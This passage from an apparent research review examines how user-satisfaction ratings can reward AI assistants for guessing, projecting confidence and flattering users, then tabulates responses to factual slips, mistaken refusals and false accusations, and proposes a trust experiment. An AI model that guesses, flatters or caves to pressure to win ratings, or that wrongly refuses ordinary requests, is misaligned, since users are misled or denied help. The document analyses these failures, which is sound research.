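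Even if raters knew which answers were false and gave each of those the lowest mark of 1, a guess would earn an average of 1 + 2.77*q*, where *q* is the chance that it is right. The assistant would still score higher by guessing than by refusing whenever *q* was above 33%. To make it refuse unless it was at least 80% sure, the developer would have to score a wrong answer at about −5.5, which ordinary satisfaction ratings don't allow because their scale runs from 1 to 5.

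Ratings may favour other kinds of false reassurance in the same way. In an exploratory analysis, Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied when the AI seemed more confident, which would count against an AI that says "I'm not sure". Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with changing people's minds. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite Shapira and colleagues, who conclude on theoretical grounds that training increases agreement with users whenever the learned reward favours agreeing with them over correcting them.

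This doesn't show that user ratings made current assistants like this. Developers also train on tests with known answers and on written principles, and a model that abandons only 1.3% of settled facts under pressure has evidently learned more than how to please users. The cause of sycophancy is also disputed, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* shows. Nahar and colleagues recommend scoring the correctness of answers, the appropriateness of refusals and users' opinions separately, so that developers can see when one improves at the expense of another.

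### The response that fits each failure

The best response depends on who was at fault and on what the user needs to know next. This table gives the response that the evidence favours in four common cases:

| What happened | Response the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual slip | Correct it promptly, say what was wrong and show something the user can check; keep any apology short | Moderate that self-correction protects credibility better than correction by others; weak that the resulting trust matches reliability |
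| Mistaken refusal | Answer the question and say plainly that the request was fine | Weak; people clearly dislike these refusals, but there is hardly any research on recovering from them |
| Justified refusal | Keep to it, say openly that it is a refusal, give the true reason and offer help that is safe | Moderate that a reason makes an occasional refusal more acceptable; weak for trust, which rests mainly on one small robot experiment |
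| False accusation by the user | Keep the answer or the work, show the grounds for it and ask what the user's claim rests on | Strong that giving way can do harm; weak on how users' trust responds when the assistant holds firm |

In the first case, an assistant that knows it is weak on a subject should also say so before its next answer. Moderate evidence supports this, provided the assistant expresses doubt mostly when it is likely to be wrong.

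The row on mistaken refusals is based mostly on reasoning. An assistant that gives the answer a minute later shows that it can and will help, which is better evidence than an apology. But changing its answer may also encourage the user to retry requests it was right to refuse. The assistant would make this less likely by saying what it had misunderstood. For example, it could say "I took this for a question about harming a dog, but I see now that yours is ill," if that is the real reason its answer changed.

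When a user falsely accuses the assistant of a mistake, it has to check its answer again and change it only if it finds an error. It can't simply insist, because users are often right when they object. An assistant that never gave way would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, but it would also never correct a wrong one.

### A test that would settle more

Most of the weak entries in the table are weak because researchers varied what the machine said but kept its actual reliability fixed. A better experiment would vary both. Jones and colleagues varied the adviser's reliability, but their advisers did nothing to repair trust.

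Suppose people ask an assistant ten questions a day for four weeks. The assistant is right 95% of the time for half of the people and 75% of the time for the other half. Within each half, some people who complain about an error get only the next answer, some get an apology, and some get a correction and a source. Participants write down their own answer before they see the assistant's. The next day, they learn the correct answers to a random selection of the questions, since without feedback they could hardly tell which version of the assistant they had. The questions would have to be ones where a wrong answer does no harm, such as quiz questions with small prizes.

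The main result would be two figures for each group and week: the share of right answers that people followed and the share of wrong answers they followed. If apologies raised the first from 80% to 85% and the second from 40% to 45%, they would have made people more compliant without making them better at judging answers. A response that helps people judge should widen the gap between the two figures and raise reliance on the better assistant more than on the worse one. Researchers would also have to count the people who drop out, because a response that drives users away from the 75% assistant and keeps them with the 95% one helps match trust to reliability.

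Such a study would need about 3,100 people, nearly 800 in each of four groups, to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between the two assistants in the effect of an apology. Collecting hundreds of answers from each person would reduce the noise and might lower that number. Few university laboratories could recruit and keep that many people for a month, but the companies that run assistants already have the users and could add questions with known answers for those who agree to take part.
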